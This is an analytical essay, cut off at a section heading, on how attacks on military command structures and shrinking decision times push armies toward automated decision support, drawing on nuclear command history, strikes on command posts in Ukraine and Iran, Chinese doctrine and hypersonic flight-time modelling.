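# How threats to military command structures push armed forces toward automated decision support

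## What a military command structure does and why it is attacked

Command and control consists of the people, procedures and communications through which a commander learns what is happening and directs forces. Its most visible part is the command post, where a commander and staff direct a unit. A command post may be a cluster of tents or vehicles in the field, a bunker or sometimes an aircraft, and it serves a larger organisation called a headquarters. Armed forces expect an enemy to attack command and control early in a war, by missile, cyber attack or killing leaders, because troops who receive no orders or warnings fight badly even if most of their weapons survive.

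Armed forces have also been adding software to their headquarters to sort warnings, rank targets and propose actions, and a few designs would start retaliation without a new human order. One explanation is that threats to command leave commanders with less time, fewer staff or broken communications, and software compensates for these losses. How far this explanation holds depends on what a headquarters does and which parts of that work an attack prevents.

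### The command cycle

A military command structure works in a loop of six steps: sense, assess, decide, transmit, execute and check. Official lists divide the steps differently but cover much the same ground. According to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), for example, the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review lists five functions, from detection and warning to the direction of forces. The loop is similar in an army brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, and in the nuclear command of the United States. Nuclear command and control means the warning sensors, decision procedures and communications that a state uses to order, or to prevent, the use of nuclear weapons. The usual abbreviation is NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications.

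A brigade uses drones to find targets, such as an armoured column on a road. If it loses the drones or the radio links to them, it still has all its artillery, but its gunners are firing at where the enemy was an hour ago. In a nuclear attack, infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and large radars in Alaska, Greenland and England then track the missiles on the polar route. Without these satellites and radars, a president might learn of the attack only from the first explosion.

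The brigade's intelligence officers then have to judge what the sighting means, including whether the column is the main attack or a feint. Without them, the commander gets only contradictory messages. American officers assess missile warnings in a series of secure conferences, which move from checking the data to preparing a response as the evidence grows stronger. If assessment fails, they can mistake a malfunction for an attack or dismiss a real attack as a malfunction. A training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 each produced false warnings of a Soviet attack. Hays recounts that the Defense Department responded with guidance on confirming a warning through two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared.

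A brigade commander decides whether to commit the reserve. If a missile kills the commander, a deputy takes over, with some confusion. Nuclear authority in the United States rests with the president, who proves his identity with codes on a card and chooses among strike options in a briefcase that a military aide carries. Replacing the president is much harder than replacing a brigade commander, because somebody has to find the successor, confirm that person's identity and connect them to the forces, perhaps within minutes. If the ground command centres stop working, a senior officer aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures.

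A command structure has to get its orders to the units that carry them out. A brigade sends its orders by radio, and if the enemy jams the radio, the battalions carry on with the last order they heard, which may be wrong by evening. *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) describes how a nuclear order goes from the president to a processing centre, normally the Pentagon war room. Officers there add authentication and unlock codes, then send the order simultaneously to every other nuclear command post and directly to the commanders of submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. Submerged submarines receive orders on very low frequencies, which aircraft can transmit through long trailing wires. If all these paths fail, working missiles will not be fired because their crews never receive the order.

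Ordinary combat already attacks the execution step, in which a brigade's guns fire or its tanks move. In a nuclear force, crews check the message against sealed codes, two people have to act together, and on most American weapons an electronic lock called the permissive action link has to be opened first. The command then checks the results. A brigade that cannot see the result of its fire may shell wrecks, or drive into guns it believed it had destroyed. A nuclear command needs to know which of its own forces survive, and it needs working links to limit or end a war, since a leader without them could agree to a ceasefire but have no way to tell the submarines.

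So few people hold the authority to decide in the nuclear command that a failure at one point can disable nearly all of it, whereas the brigade loses efficiency with each broken step. Other countries organise command in their own ways, so the American system is not a template. *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019), which summarised a workshop of fifty specialists, counted nine states with nuclear weapons and found no common standards for how their command systems should perform.

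### Decapitation, and the ways a crisis can go wrong

Decapitation is an attack meant to kill leaders or cut them off from their forces, so that those forces cannot respond in an organised way. Edelman (2026) writes in *The Three-Body Problem* that decapitating the United States would mean eliminating the president and the designated successors and damaging nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) enough to prevent retaliation. Edelman, a former Pentagon policy chief, thinks this is probably the only imaginable route to decisive victory in a nuclear war, however slight the chance of success. An attacker cannot hope to destroy the other side's weapons one by one when many of them are at sea, so destroying the organisation that fires them looks like a smaller task.

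Disabling a command system may take only a small part of an arsenal. In *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, Steinbruner (1986) estimated that either superpower could incapacitate the other's command system with 1 to 5 percent of its arsenal, and thought 1 percent would probably be enough. He did not show how he reached this estimate, and the percentage does not apply well to smaller arsenals. Each superpower then had about ten thousand strategic warheads, so 1 percent was about a hundred. China today has roughly 600 warheads in all, by Edelman's figure, so a hundred would be a sixth of its arsenal. Steinbruner's judgment that the weapons would survive an attack far better than the organisation that manages them probably still applies.

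The two levels also differ in how complete an attack must be to be worthwhile. An attacker who wrecks a brigade headquarters gains a few hours of disorder, and even a half-successful strike is worth making. Nuclear decapitation is worthwhile only if it is nearly complete, because one surviving successor with a working link to one submarine can still order retaliation.

Decapitation is a form of counterforce, which means attacking the enemy's weapons and the systems that control them rather than its cities. Fear of decapitation affects crisis stability, the absence of incentives to strike first in a crisis. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) adopts James Acton's narrower definition, which concerns only the first use of nuclear weapons. Steinbruner argued that both superpowers had every reason to avoid war, but that a threat to the coherence of their command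 gave them a powerful incentive to start one if they judged that they could no longer escape the threat.

Time pressure makes this worse, because a president facing an intercontinental attack may have no more than 15 to 30 minutes before impact. Detecting and assessing the attack, then transmitting and executing orders, take up part of that period. The rest is decision time, when a person can choose how to respond. A state that doubts its command would survive the impact may plan to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land.

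War can also widen without anyone wanting it to. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a deliberate act affects the enemy in a way the attacker did not intend. Hays notes that the American satellites that would carry nuclear orders mostly carry conventional military traffic. An enemy who disabled them to slow a conventional campaign would also damage nuclear command, and American leaders would have to guess at the motive. Accidental use occurs when a weapon is used without a valid decision, because of a malfunction, false warning or error. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have led to accidental use. Specialists at the workshop that Hayes and colleagues summarised stressed that interactions between parts can cause a catastrophic accident even when no component has failed. Several of their conclusions favour simpler systems for that reason.

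### Always and never

Nuclear command has to ensure that weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never go off otherwise. Specialists call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control.

Negative control, which prevents unauthorised use of weapons, conflicts with positive control, which ensures that they can be used when ordered. Steinbruner explained that negative control takes priority in peacetime, and the procedures for it have worked. But if a state kept those procedures unchanged in a deep crisis, an enemy could defeat it by destroying the central authorities, since nobody else could release a weapon. Armed forces therefore plan to shift toward positive control as an alert rises. If only a few people in the capital hold the codes for the permissive action links that lock the weapons, a stolen weapon is nearly useless, but so is the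 whole arsenal if those people die. Keeping copies of the codes in the field would leave the arsenal usable after their deaths, but would also make a stolen weapon easier to use.

Leaders do not fully control the shift either. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Navy hunted Soviet submarines under its own rules of engagement, and the committee around President Kennedy that was trying to manage the crisis did not know in advance. In 1973 American leaders ordered a nuclear alert as a secret signal to Moscow, apparently unaware that the public was bound to find out. Steinbruner, who describes both events, conceded that neither did any harm and that neither closely resembles a crisis between two fully developed nuclear commands. It was more a judgement than a finding when he said he expected the next crisis to be harder to manage.

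Some measures help a state both to retaliate and to avoid an unwanted strike. A second kind of warning sensor makes a false alarm less likely and a true one more credible. A radio link that survives attack lets a president order a strike or cancel one. The two goals conflict sharply when a state protects its ability to retaliate by loosening central control, as two of the remedies for vulnerable command do.

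### Five responses, and a scale of automation

A state or an army that fears for its command structure has five possible responses:

- Harden: put command posts under rock and shield their electronics, as the United States did at Raven Rock in Pennsylvania and Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado.
- Disperse: split the staff among several posts, or move it into vehicles and aircraft, so that no single strike destroys it.
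- Delegate: give lower commanders authority in advance to use weapons under stated conditions, which specialists call predelegation.
- Automate: hand part of the staff's work to software, up to the extreme of automatic retaliation, in which a counterstrike follows the loss of command without a fresh order from the top leader, whether machines or people carry it out (the Soviet system Perimeter is the best-known example).
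- Strike first: attack while one's own command still works.

Schneider and colleagues observe that alerts, predelegation and automation may ease the pressure to strike first, but that they reduce safety and control. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* places the greater danger outside the United States, in countries whose command systems are becoming more vulnerable and whose efforts to protect them could lead to an arms race or to accidental or unauthorised war.

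"Automation" is a broad term that is easier to understand when split into five steps. Software that handles incoming aircraft for an air defence unit can illustrate them.

1. It displays data: each aircraft appears on a map.
2. It ranks the data: the aircraft that would arrive soonest go to the top of a list.
3. It recommends: a particular battery should fire at a particular aircraft, and an officer accepts or refuses.
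4. It acts unless a person vetoes the action: the battery fires when a countdown ends, and the officer can stop it.
5. It acts alone, as the last-ditch guns on some warships can when the crew sets them to automatic.

The first three steps are decision support, in which software gathers, ranks or interprets information or proposes actions, and a person makes the choice. The last two are automated decisions, which a machine carries out under preset conditions without a person approving the specific action.

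Most current command systems are said to be on the first three steps. The evidence for American nuclear command is largely official promises. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that artificial intelligence would speed up human decisions and that a human would stay "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Congress had already adopted a policy statement that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out such a decision. Hays, who reports both, also notes that the rules for certifying nuclear command systems are classified, so outsiders cannot check whether practice matches the promises. The third step can also become more like the fourth in practice. People tend to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves, a habit that psychologists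 call automation bias, and an officer with ten seconds to refuse a recommendation may in effect have only a veto.

The causal claim is that threats deprive the command cycle of time, people or connections, and armed forces use software to make up for the loss. A program might sort warnings when fast missiles shorten assessment, draft orders after a strike kills half the staff, or work from the last data received when jamming cuts a unit off. This is plausible, but armed forces buy software for other reasons too. Edelman names age as perhaps the biggest single strain on American NC3, and a state would have to replace worn-out equipment, almost certainly with digital equipment, even if it had no enemies. Supporting the claim requires cases where the threat came first and commanders chose a program over a bunker or a second command post.

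### Where the worry came from

American officials' worry about decapitation has come in waves. Edelman dates the first to the period after Sputnik, when long-range missiles on land and in submarines made a sudden attack on the national leadership conceivable. Another came in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Soviet missiles were becoming more accurate and carrying several warheads each, and a low-flying submarine missile that could hit Washington with very little warning was in prospect. Between these waves, the subject lacked money and attention.

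The field still draws on the literature of the second wave. The Australian strategist Desmond Ball asked in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981) whether leaders could keep a nuclear exchange limited once it had begun, and he thought the prospects were dismal. Steinbruner's article "Nuclear Decapitation" followed in the winter of 1981–82, and Paul Bracken's *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* in 1983. In *Strategic Command and Control* (1985), Blair traced three decades of attempts to protect the American system through procedures, spare communication channels and survival tactics. He concluded that it remained vulnerable to improved Soviet weapons and to the physical effects of massive nuclear detonations.

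Ashton Carter (1985), a physicist who later became US secretary of defense, explained in *Scientific American* why so much of this had suddenly become public. Officials had long treated the subject as too sensitive to discuss, but many of them apparently decided that command would never get the attention it deserved without more prominence. Some of the alarm, then, came from people who wanted funding, which is a reason to read the more lurid scenarios with care, such as the claim that the United States was a "paper tiger" unable to retaliate. Carter also warned, in a passage that Schneider and colleagues quote, that alarming analyses could make the superpower commands fear their own vulnerability so much that they took seriously the need to strike first.

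The film *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager breaks into an American nuclear command computer, prompted President Reagan to order a review. The review led to the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), which Schneider and colleagues treat as the first major warning about cyber operations and nuclear stability. That reading is generous, because the directive deals with government communications and computers in general, and its released text, which has a deletion, never mentions nuclear command. It does describe the weakness accurately: telecommunications and computing were merging, the merged systems were easy to intercept or enter, and foreign states already had the means to do so, which terrorists and criminals could also acquire. Old analogue equipment protected nuclear command from some of these risks. In 2017 the United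 States began a modernisation that devotes more than $77 billion, by Schneider and colleagues' figure, to replacing such equipment with digital computing and communications.

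## Strikes on headquarters and the move to small, dispersed staffs

Most public evidence about attacks on command posts comes from Ukraine, where both sides have targeted each other's headquarters since 2022. This evidence covers battalion, brigade and army headquarters. The obvious recent example of an attack on a national leadership is the American and Israeli strike that killed Iran's supreme leader in February 2026.

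### How an army finds a command post

A command post has to talk to its units, and its radio transmissions are often the first thing to reveal its position. Receivers in several places take bearings on a transmission, and the bearings cross near its source. *Lessons Learned from the Ukrainian Territorial Defense Forces* (Ullrich and Moriarty, 2024) summarises for the US Army a Ukrainian manual on running a battalion command post. According to the manual, Russian electronic-warfare crews then send a drone to the approximate location. Its operator looks for signs of a staff at work, such as parked vehicles, wheel tracks and a Starlink satellite dish, and artillery or missiles then hit the site.

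When a command post transmits on a powerful long-range radio, the enemy can often target the area in less than 15 minutes. This is a soldiers' rule of thumb, not backed by a list of timed strikes, and it does not apply to equipment that emits weaker signals.

Phones and Wi-Fi can also reveal a post's location, though this is a smaller problem. The manual bans mobile phones at the post, keeps routers at or below ground level and puts radio antennas some distance away, so that a shell aimed at the signal misses the staff. Villagers or captured soldiers may also reveal the location, so only those who work at the post or deal with it directly should know where it is. Ukrainian battalion posts are usually 2 to 5 kilometres from the front line, which leaves little margin for mistakes.

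Large headquarters are hard to hide. *The Graveyard of Command Posts* (Beagle, Slider and Arrol, 2023) describes American command posts as clusters of tents with dozens of generators and vehicles and many antennas. It reproduces a map of radio emissions from an American brigade training at Fort Irwin, California, on which the command posts and supply sites are among the brightest patches.

### Chornobaivka and after

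Chornobaivka is a village with an airfield on the edge of Kherson, in southern Ukraine. Russian forces occupied it in February 2022 and ran headquarters there until they withdrew in November. Beagle and colleagues count at least 22 successful Ukrainian attacks on command posts there over those eight months. The attacks hit the headquarters of two armies (the 8th and 49th Combined Arms Armies), an army corps, an air assault division and an air assault regiment. Ukrainian officials say that a strike on 25 March killed Lieutenant General Yakov Rezantsev, who commanded the 49th Army, and the commander of the 8th Army narrowly escaped. Ukraine did this with a small air force and few long-range weapons.

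Beagle and colleagues, three serving US Army officers, argue that the loss of command sapped the Russians' momentum and led to their expulsion. The first claim is easier to accept than the second, because one of their own references, a Forbes report from July 2022, describes Ukrainian artillery destroying the bridges behind the same Russian force. An army that cannot get ammunition across a river may have to leave even if its headquarters work well. The number of strikes is also evidence against a strong version of their argument. If the Ukrainians could hit headquarters in one small area 22 times, the Russians must have kept repairing or replacing them.

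The article also reports that more than 1,500 Russian officers had been killed by early 2023, including ten generals and 152 colonels and lieutenant colonels, but these are deaths across the whole war, and many of these officers may have died nowhere near a headquarters. Some of the generals were exposed because Russian communications were so poor that they had to go forward to supervise even simple operations. Beagle and colleagues concede that this problem was peculiar to Russia, but they warn American readers against taking comfort from it. A photograph of a wrecked Russian command post from March 2022 shows vehicles and shelters arranged much as they are at an American post on exercise.

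*Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that by August 2025 Russian units were increasingly using drones to systematically identify Ukrainian command posts, radars, jammers, artillery and drone pilots. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, which draws on a visit in October 2025, reports that vehicles can hardly move within 15 kilometres of the front and that the Ukrainians are building headquarters deep underground. Ukraine still attacks command posts too. Buzzard (2026), in *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough*, lists command and control among the targets that Ukraine has shown it can disrupt well behind the Russian front. Buzzard is well placed to know, having led the American military assistance group for Ukraine and made more than 30 trips there, but he does not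 quantify the effect.

### The strike on Iran's leaders

On the morning of 28 February 2026, an Israeli attack on the leadership compound in central Tehran killed Ali Khamenei, who had ruled Iran for more than 35 years. *'Thought they'd never be caught'* (Williams, 2026) also reports the deaths of Mohammad Pakpour, the head of the Revolutionary Guards; Aziz Nasirzadeh, the defence minister; and Ali Shamkhani, Khamenei's military adviser. Iranian authorities confirmed that Abdolrahim Mousavi, the chief of staff of the armed forces, had died too, according to Politis' *Video shows strike on Khamenei residence as CIA intelligence details emerge*. Israel claimed to have killed seven senior defence and intelligence officials and to have targeted 30 leaders in all, according to Axios' *Iranian state media confirms Supreme Leader Khamenei is dead* (2026).

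The attack depended more on long surveillance than on speed. Williams relays a New York Times report that the CIA had tracked Khamenei for months and learned that he would meet senior officials at the compound that morning. The Financial Times reported that Israel had hacked Tehran's road cameras years earlier, including those around the compound, and used them to identify the guards and learn their routines. The planners had intended to attack at night but changed the time to catch the meeting, according to The Week's *Decapitation strike on Khamenei* (2026). Missiles hit the compound at about 9:40, two hours and five minutes after the jets took off. Stories like these often come from officials who want their reach to look impressive, so the details deserve some caution.

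If they are broadly right, the Iranian leaders died because they met in a known building at a time the enemy had learned, and better software in the headquarters would not have saved them. Meeting elsewhere, or in separate places, might have helped. A shelter might not have been enough, since Israeli television reported that about 30 bombs fell on the compound and that Khamenei was believed to be underground at the time.

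The strike was more successful at killing leaders than most planners could hope for, but it did not stop Iran from hitting back. Politis' *Israel Says Iran's Supreme Leader Killed in Major Strikes* shows that Iran fired missiles at Israel and at several countries that host American bases before it had confirmed Khamenei's death. By 1 March the war was spreading across the region and disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Khamenei Killed as US and Israel Strike Iran in Widening War* (2026).

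Part of the leadership had apparently survived. An early Middle East Eye report cited a state media list of unharmed officials that included the president, the foreign minister and the commander of the regular army. The list is weak evidence on its own, because the same report cited an official's assurance that Khamenei was safe. A week later Iran named Khamenei's son Mojtaba as supreme leader. He had survived the attack, though Iranian officials said he was wounded, and by July he had still not appeared in public.

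It is harder to say how well Iran's command worked after the strike, because crews can fire missiles at targets chosen before the war without much help from a headquarters, especially if lower commanders already have the authority to fire. Iran might also have fought far better with its generals alive. The case therefore does not show that killing commanders is useless in a conventional war.

The attack is much more discouraging for anyone who hopes to disarm a nuclear state by striking its leaders. The attackers had months of surveillance, tactical surprise and a group of leaders gathered in one room, yet Iran still launched missiles the same day. If even a few of those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the attack would have been a disaster for the attackers.

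### What Chinese doctrine aims at

Chinese military writers aim to paralyse the enemy's whole "operational system", the network of command, sensors, weapons and supply through which an army fights, rather than only kill its leaders. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), a RAND Corporation study, uses Chinese military textbooks, journals and official papers to examine how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects to win a modern war. PLA writers had studied the American-led victories over Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999. In Kosovo, Yugoslavia lost even though its army survived relatively intact. The PLA writers concluded that a force can win by paralysing the enemy's operational system without annihilating its army.

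Engstrom found four kinds of target in this literature, roughly in order of importance:

- the flow of information, above all the data links that keep commanders informed;
- the essential functions of the system, such as command, reconnaissance and firepower;
- the physical sites and networks that carry out those functions;
- the timing of the enemy's cycle of reconnaissance, control, attack and evaluation.

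An enemy can disrupt a staff's timing without attacking its headquarters. Suppose a staff has found a target and chosen a missile battery to hit it. If the enemy destroys the battery just before the order arrives, the staff has to notice the loss, find another battery and start the cycle again, and by then the target may have moved. A staff that expects such attacks has a reason to want software that reassigns targets quickly, even if its own command post is safe.

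Freese (2025), in *Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training*, puts command first in the order of attack, followed by advanced weapons, support, and finally morale. Jamming and cyber attack may be the main effort, with missiles in support. Freese's table of likely targets runs from corps command posts up to national command centres and nuclear command and control. Of these, nuclear command and control is the alarming target because attacking it risks inadvertent escalation.

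The table, though, is an American officer's aid for training exercises, not a Chinese target list. Engstrom warned that much of what he described was aspirational and that Chinese theorists were still debating it. Wuthnow's course slides, *PLA Systems Attack*, show that American military education still uses the theory. But Wuthnow and Freese both cite Engstrom, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, although Freese also cites Chinese textbooks in translation.

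### Digging in, moving and splitting up

Armies have adopted most of the available ways to protect command posts at once. Ullrich and Moriarty report Ukrainian advice to use the basement of an unremarkable building with thick walls and to avoid official bomb shelters and public buildings, which the Russians can find on a map. Decoys also help. From the air, a pot lid painted white with a cable running from it can pass for a Starlink dish, and trousers on a washing line suggest that a decoy site is occupied. The real post should show as little movement as possible, and its staff can fly their own drone overhead to check.

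Some Ukrainian posts rely on movement instead. Adevărul's *Lecția dură a războiului din Ucraina pentru NATO* reports that many command centres for drone units work from trucks or armoured vehicles and change position often, sometimes several times a day. Taras Berezovets, an official of the Territorial Defence Forces, said others go as deep underground as possible, which costs more.

Each of these measures has drawbacks. Ullrich and Moriarty judge that setting up or moving a command post is one of the most dangerous things a unit can do. An advance party has to scout and guard the new site and get power and communications working before the staff arrives, and an enemy who spots the preparations learns something about the unit's plans. Where drones have made roads almost impassable, staying in the basement may be safer than moving. Beagle and colleagues complain that even on exercise, American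 posts spend so much effort packing up and setting up again that operations slow down without any enemy interference.

Deeper bunkers also offer only limited protection. Forces News, reporting on research by RUSI, lists the Kinzhal, Zircon and Oreshnik among the missiles that Russia has fired at underground and sensitive targets. A bunker still forces the attacker to use a scarce and expensive weapon. Small countries have fewer places to hide their command centres. Dnes.bg's *Украйна даде военен урок на НАТО* points out that Ukraine is nearly ten times the size of Latvia, and that a Latvian command centre that crossed into a neighbouring state would need permission, supplies and compatible communications.

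NATO armies are moving in the same direction, though unevenly. The US Army was already testing smaller command posts by February 2024, according to *Army units must trim command posts, add drones to survive* (South, 2024). *The Army's C2 transformation effort surges across the Pacific* (U.S. Army) describes a brigade commander in Hawaii who, in November 2025, was preparing to direct his unit on the move from a mobile post with a live map of the battle.

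Admiral Pierre Vandier, who runs NATO's transformation command, expects command posts with several hundred officers to gradually disappear. According to Dnevnik.hr's *Kraj velikih vojnih baza*, he reasons that cloud systems can store the data and produce the analysis without the officers having to be in one place. In March 2025, NATO acquired Palantir's Maven Smart System, which brings artificial intelligence into its operations.

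In May 2026, however, a NATO corps headquarters responded to the threat by sheltering underground without reducing its staff. Glavcom's *НАТО вивчає досвід України та готується до підземної війни* reports that the headquarters put up to 500 staff on disused platforms at Charing Cross station in London and rehearsed the defence of Estonia with about 100,000 troops. The staff also used artificial intelligence, which looks more like a response to the 10-plus terabytes of data they handled each day than to the threat.

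Beagle and colleagues show the link between threat and software more clearly, in a chart that compares what makes a command post effective with what helps it survive. A post is more effective with more people, specialists who talk face to face, and data stored on site, but it is more likely to survive with fewer people forward, help from staff elsewhere, and "automation supported processes". They propose replacing each large staff tent with a node of three or four armoured vehicles, spread widely and joined by a network. In this case, at least, officers who expect missiles ask for software so they can manage with fewer people at the front.

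But by their own account, American command posts also filled up with servers and applications in the twenty years after 2001, when hardly anyone could shell them. Commanders wanted more information, and each new tool required people and equipment to run it. American headquarters grew over that period, although software can make a staff smaller.

### A staffing example

An example with invented numbers shows why a smaller staff creates demand for software. Suppose a brigade command post has 90 people working in two shifts of 45. Drone crews, battalions and supply units send it 600 reports an hour, and each report takes one person three minutes to read, check and enter on the map. That is 1,800 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy 30 people. The other 15 on shift plan, coordinate artillery and advise the commander.

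For example, after a missile strike on a neighbouring brigade, a commander might move into four vehicles with a staff of 12, six to a shift. Six people who do nothing else can read 120 reports an hour. If a program merges duplicates, discards routine messages and passes on one report in ten, the headquarters can receive 1,200 reports an hour and the shift still has only 120 to read.

| | Large post | Small post without software | Small post with software |
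|---|---|---|---|
| People on duty | 45 | 6 | 6 |
| Reports arriving per hour | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Reports that people read | 600 | 120 | 60 |
| People free to plan and advise | 15 | 0 | 3 |

The program makes the small post workable, but the staff never sees 540 of the reports that arrive each hour. If even one in a hundred of those matters, the staff misses five or six important reports every hour, and nobody on duty has time to look for them.

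The commander has two other options. The remaining staff could read the reports at a site far to the rear and send forward only what matters, but this fails if the enemy jams the link. Or the battalions could deal with most of their own reports and act on their own judgement. The US Army already encourages this through mission command, in which subordinates carry out the commander's intent without waiting for detailed orders. This needs little software or bandwidth, but the brigade commander sees less of the battle and will find it harder to shift guns or reserves from one battalion to another.

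Lower-bandwidth links also increase the demand for automation. Ten live drone videos at 3 megabits per second each need 30 megabits per second. If the 600 reports are text messages of about 2,000 characters, they need less than 3 kilobits per second, roughly a ten-thousandth as much. A program that analyzes the video near where the drone crew receives it, and sends a line of text when it detects a tank, lets the brigade manage with much less bandwidth. The officers who receive the text then have to either trust the detection or request the picture, which uses more bandwidth.

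### Power and bandwidth

Running decision-support software can make a command post easier to find. If the software runs in the vehicles, the post needs computers and a generator. The generator makes noise and heat, and the trucks that bring its fuel leave tracks. If the software runs in a distant data centre, the post needs a fast, steady connection, which requires a dish or antenna that Russian drone crews already know how to look for.

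Beagle and colleagues admit that their network of small nodes would make assured communications even more important and would need a lot of bandwidth. They hope that better satellites and quantum communications will provide that bandwidth, and perhaps remove the need for antennas that give away a command post's position. It is reasonable to expect better satellites, but quantum links for moving vehicles were still a research goal when they wrote.

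If all 10 terabytes in the Charing Cross exercise had come from outside, the flow would have averaged about 0.9 gigabits per second, day and night. A headquarters in an Underground station can receive that by cable, but a truck that moves several times a day has to rely mostly on radio or satellite, because laying a cable to each new position would take time and leave a trail.

Radio silence is the hardest case for a small command post. A commander who hears drones overhead may order every transmitter off. A post that depends on a distant data centre then loses its software and its contact with specialists in the rear. Its six staff are left with a map that is going out of date and whatever the computers in their vehicles can do offline.

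## Missile flight times and the minutes left for a decision

A small command post has too few people to read the reports it receives. A president under nuclear attack has plenty of people but very few minutes. A simple subtraction gives a rough idea of how many:

decision time = flight time − (detection + assessment + conference + transmission + execution)

The terms in brackets are steps of the command cycle, measured in minutes. The conference, in which officers brief the president and set out the options, is timed separately from assessment.

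A Russian intercontinental missile might take 30 minutes to reach the United States. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, published a timeline in which an American satellite detects such a launch after one minute. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, estimates that the president would have at most twelve minutes to decide, and that executing a launch order would take two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine missiles. Subtracting detection, the maximum decision time and the execution time for land-based missiles from 30 minutes leaves about 15 minutes for assessment, conference and transmission. This is an inference from these figures, and the true number could be higher because the president may have less than twelve minutes.

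Checking, briefing and passing messages therefore take up about half of the flight, and software could shorten these steps. Halving the 15 minutes they take would give the president about 19 minutes instead of 12. Hays similarly hopes that clearer warning data could leave time for longer conferences among more people. He adds that some experts fear automated aids at this stage could make a miscalculation more likely.

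### Ballistic missiles, gliders and cruise missiles

A ballistic missile's rocket burns for a few minutes, and its warhead then coasts to the target, mostly above the atmosphere. On the path to another continent that takes the least energy, the warhead climbs higher than 1,000 km. The missile can also fly a flatter path, called a depressed trajectory, by turning sharply toward the target while the rocket is still burning. This path is lower and shorter, but reaching the same range requires a more powerful rocket.

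A boost-glide vehicle starts on a similar rocket. It soon drops back into the upper atmosphere, pulls up and glides without power for thousands of kilometres before diving at the target. A hypersonic cruise missile also needs a rocket to get up to speed, but then flies on a scramjet, an engine that takes its oxygen from the air. *Hypersonic Weapons* (Wright and Tracy, 2023) puts the speed of these cruise missiles at Mach 5 to 10 and their range at up to a couple of thousand kilometres.

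"Hypersonic" means faster than Mach 5, or five times the speed of sound. Any ballistic missile with a range of more than a few hundred kilometres is also that fast, so speed alone does not distinguish the new weapons from the old ones. The term "hypersonic weapons" usually refers to gliders and cruise missiles.

Hypersonic weapons are often said to shorten warning time. According to a paper published by DIACC, an air-power conference in Dubai, they "compress decision timelines" and may create pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them. In 2019 the head of US Strategic Command told the Senate that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes to reach its target and that a hypersonic weapon could take half that time or less, depending on its design and launch point.

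### What the modelling found

In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, Tracy and Wright (2021) tested the claim by simulating missile flights. They modelled a glider based on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle, and a ballistic warhead of the same weight, each launched on a Minotaur IV rocket. The model calculates how gravity, lift and drag change speed, direction and height during flight.

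In the model, the glider begins its glide 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site and 49 km up, at 6.1 km per second. From then on it loses speed. A glider has to produce enough lift to hold itself up, and lift always comes with drag. The HTV-2 produced about 2.6 units of lift for each unit of drag. Wright and Tracy's later article reduces this to a short formula for the rate at which a glider slows down:

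deceleration = g × (1 − v²/vₑ²) ÷ (L/D)

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, v is the glider's speed, vₑ is the speed of a low orbit (about 8 km per second) and L/D is the ratio of lift to drag. The term in brackets accounts for the fact that a vehicle moving at close to orbital speed needs little lift to stay up. At 6 km per second, the glider loses about 1.7 metres per second every second. At 3 km per second it loses about 3.2, so its deceleration increases as it slows. A glider that starts at 6 km per second slows to half that speed after about 6,000 km.

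A glider would take about 25 minutes to fly from western Russia to the eastern United States, about five minutes less than a ballistic missile on the ordinary path. A ballistic missile on a flattened path would be faster than either. With a lighter payload of 500 kg, enough for a modern nuclear warhead, such a missile could cover 8,500 km in about 21 minutes. The Senate testimony compared a hypersonic weapon launched close to the United States with a ballistic missile launched from Russia. A ballistic missile launched from close by would also arrive in far less than 30 minutes.

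The same holds over shorter distances. Wright and Tracy compared gliders with ballistic missiles whose warheads can manoeuvre as they re-enter the atmosphere. A glider that had slowed to Mach 5 by the time it dived took about 20 percent longer than the missile over 1,000 km, and about 30 percent longer over 2,000 to 3,000 km. The DIACC paper cites their article, which supports its claim that gliders can get past some missile defences but not its claim that they save time.

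Breaking Defense (2021) questioned whether the HTV-2, which last flew in 2011, was a fair model for newer weapons. Tracy and Wright accept that a glider with a higher lift-to-drag ratio would do better. But even a glider that began its glide as the modelled one did and then lost no speed would need almost 15 minutes for the last 5,400 km of an 8,500 km flight. Its total flight time would be about 25 minutes, against 21 for the missile on a flattened trajectory. The comparison favours the missile somewhat, because its payload weighs half as much as the glider. The newer American design also has an estimated lift-to-drag ratio of only 2.2, worse than the HTV-2's.

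Tracy worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for arms control, so readers may suspect a motive. The Pentagon also had a motive, since it was asking Congress for $3.2 billion a year for these weapons. Others can check the calculation, and the range it gives for the HTV-2 (7,630 km) is close to an earlier estimate by the physicist James Acton (7,500 km).

### The subtraction for five attacks

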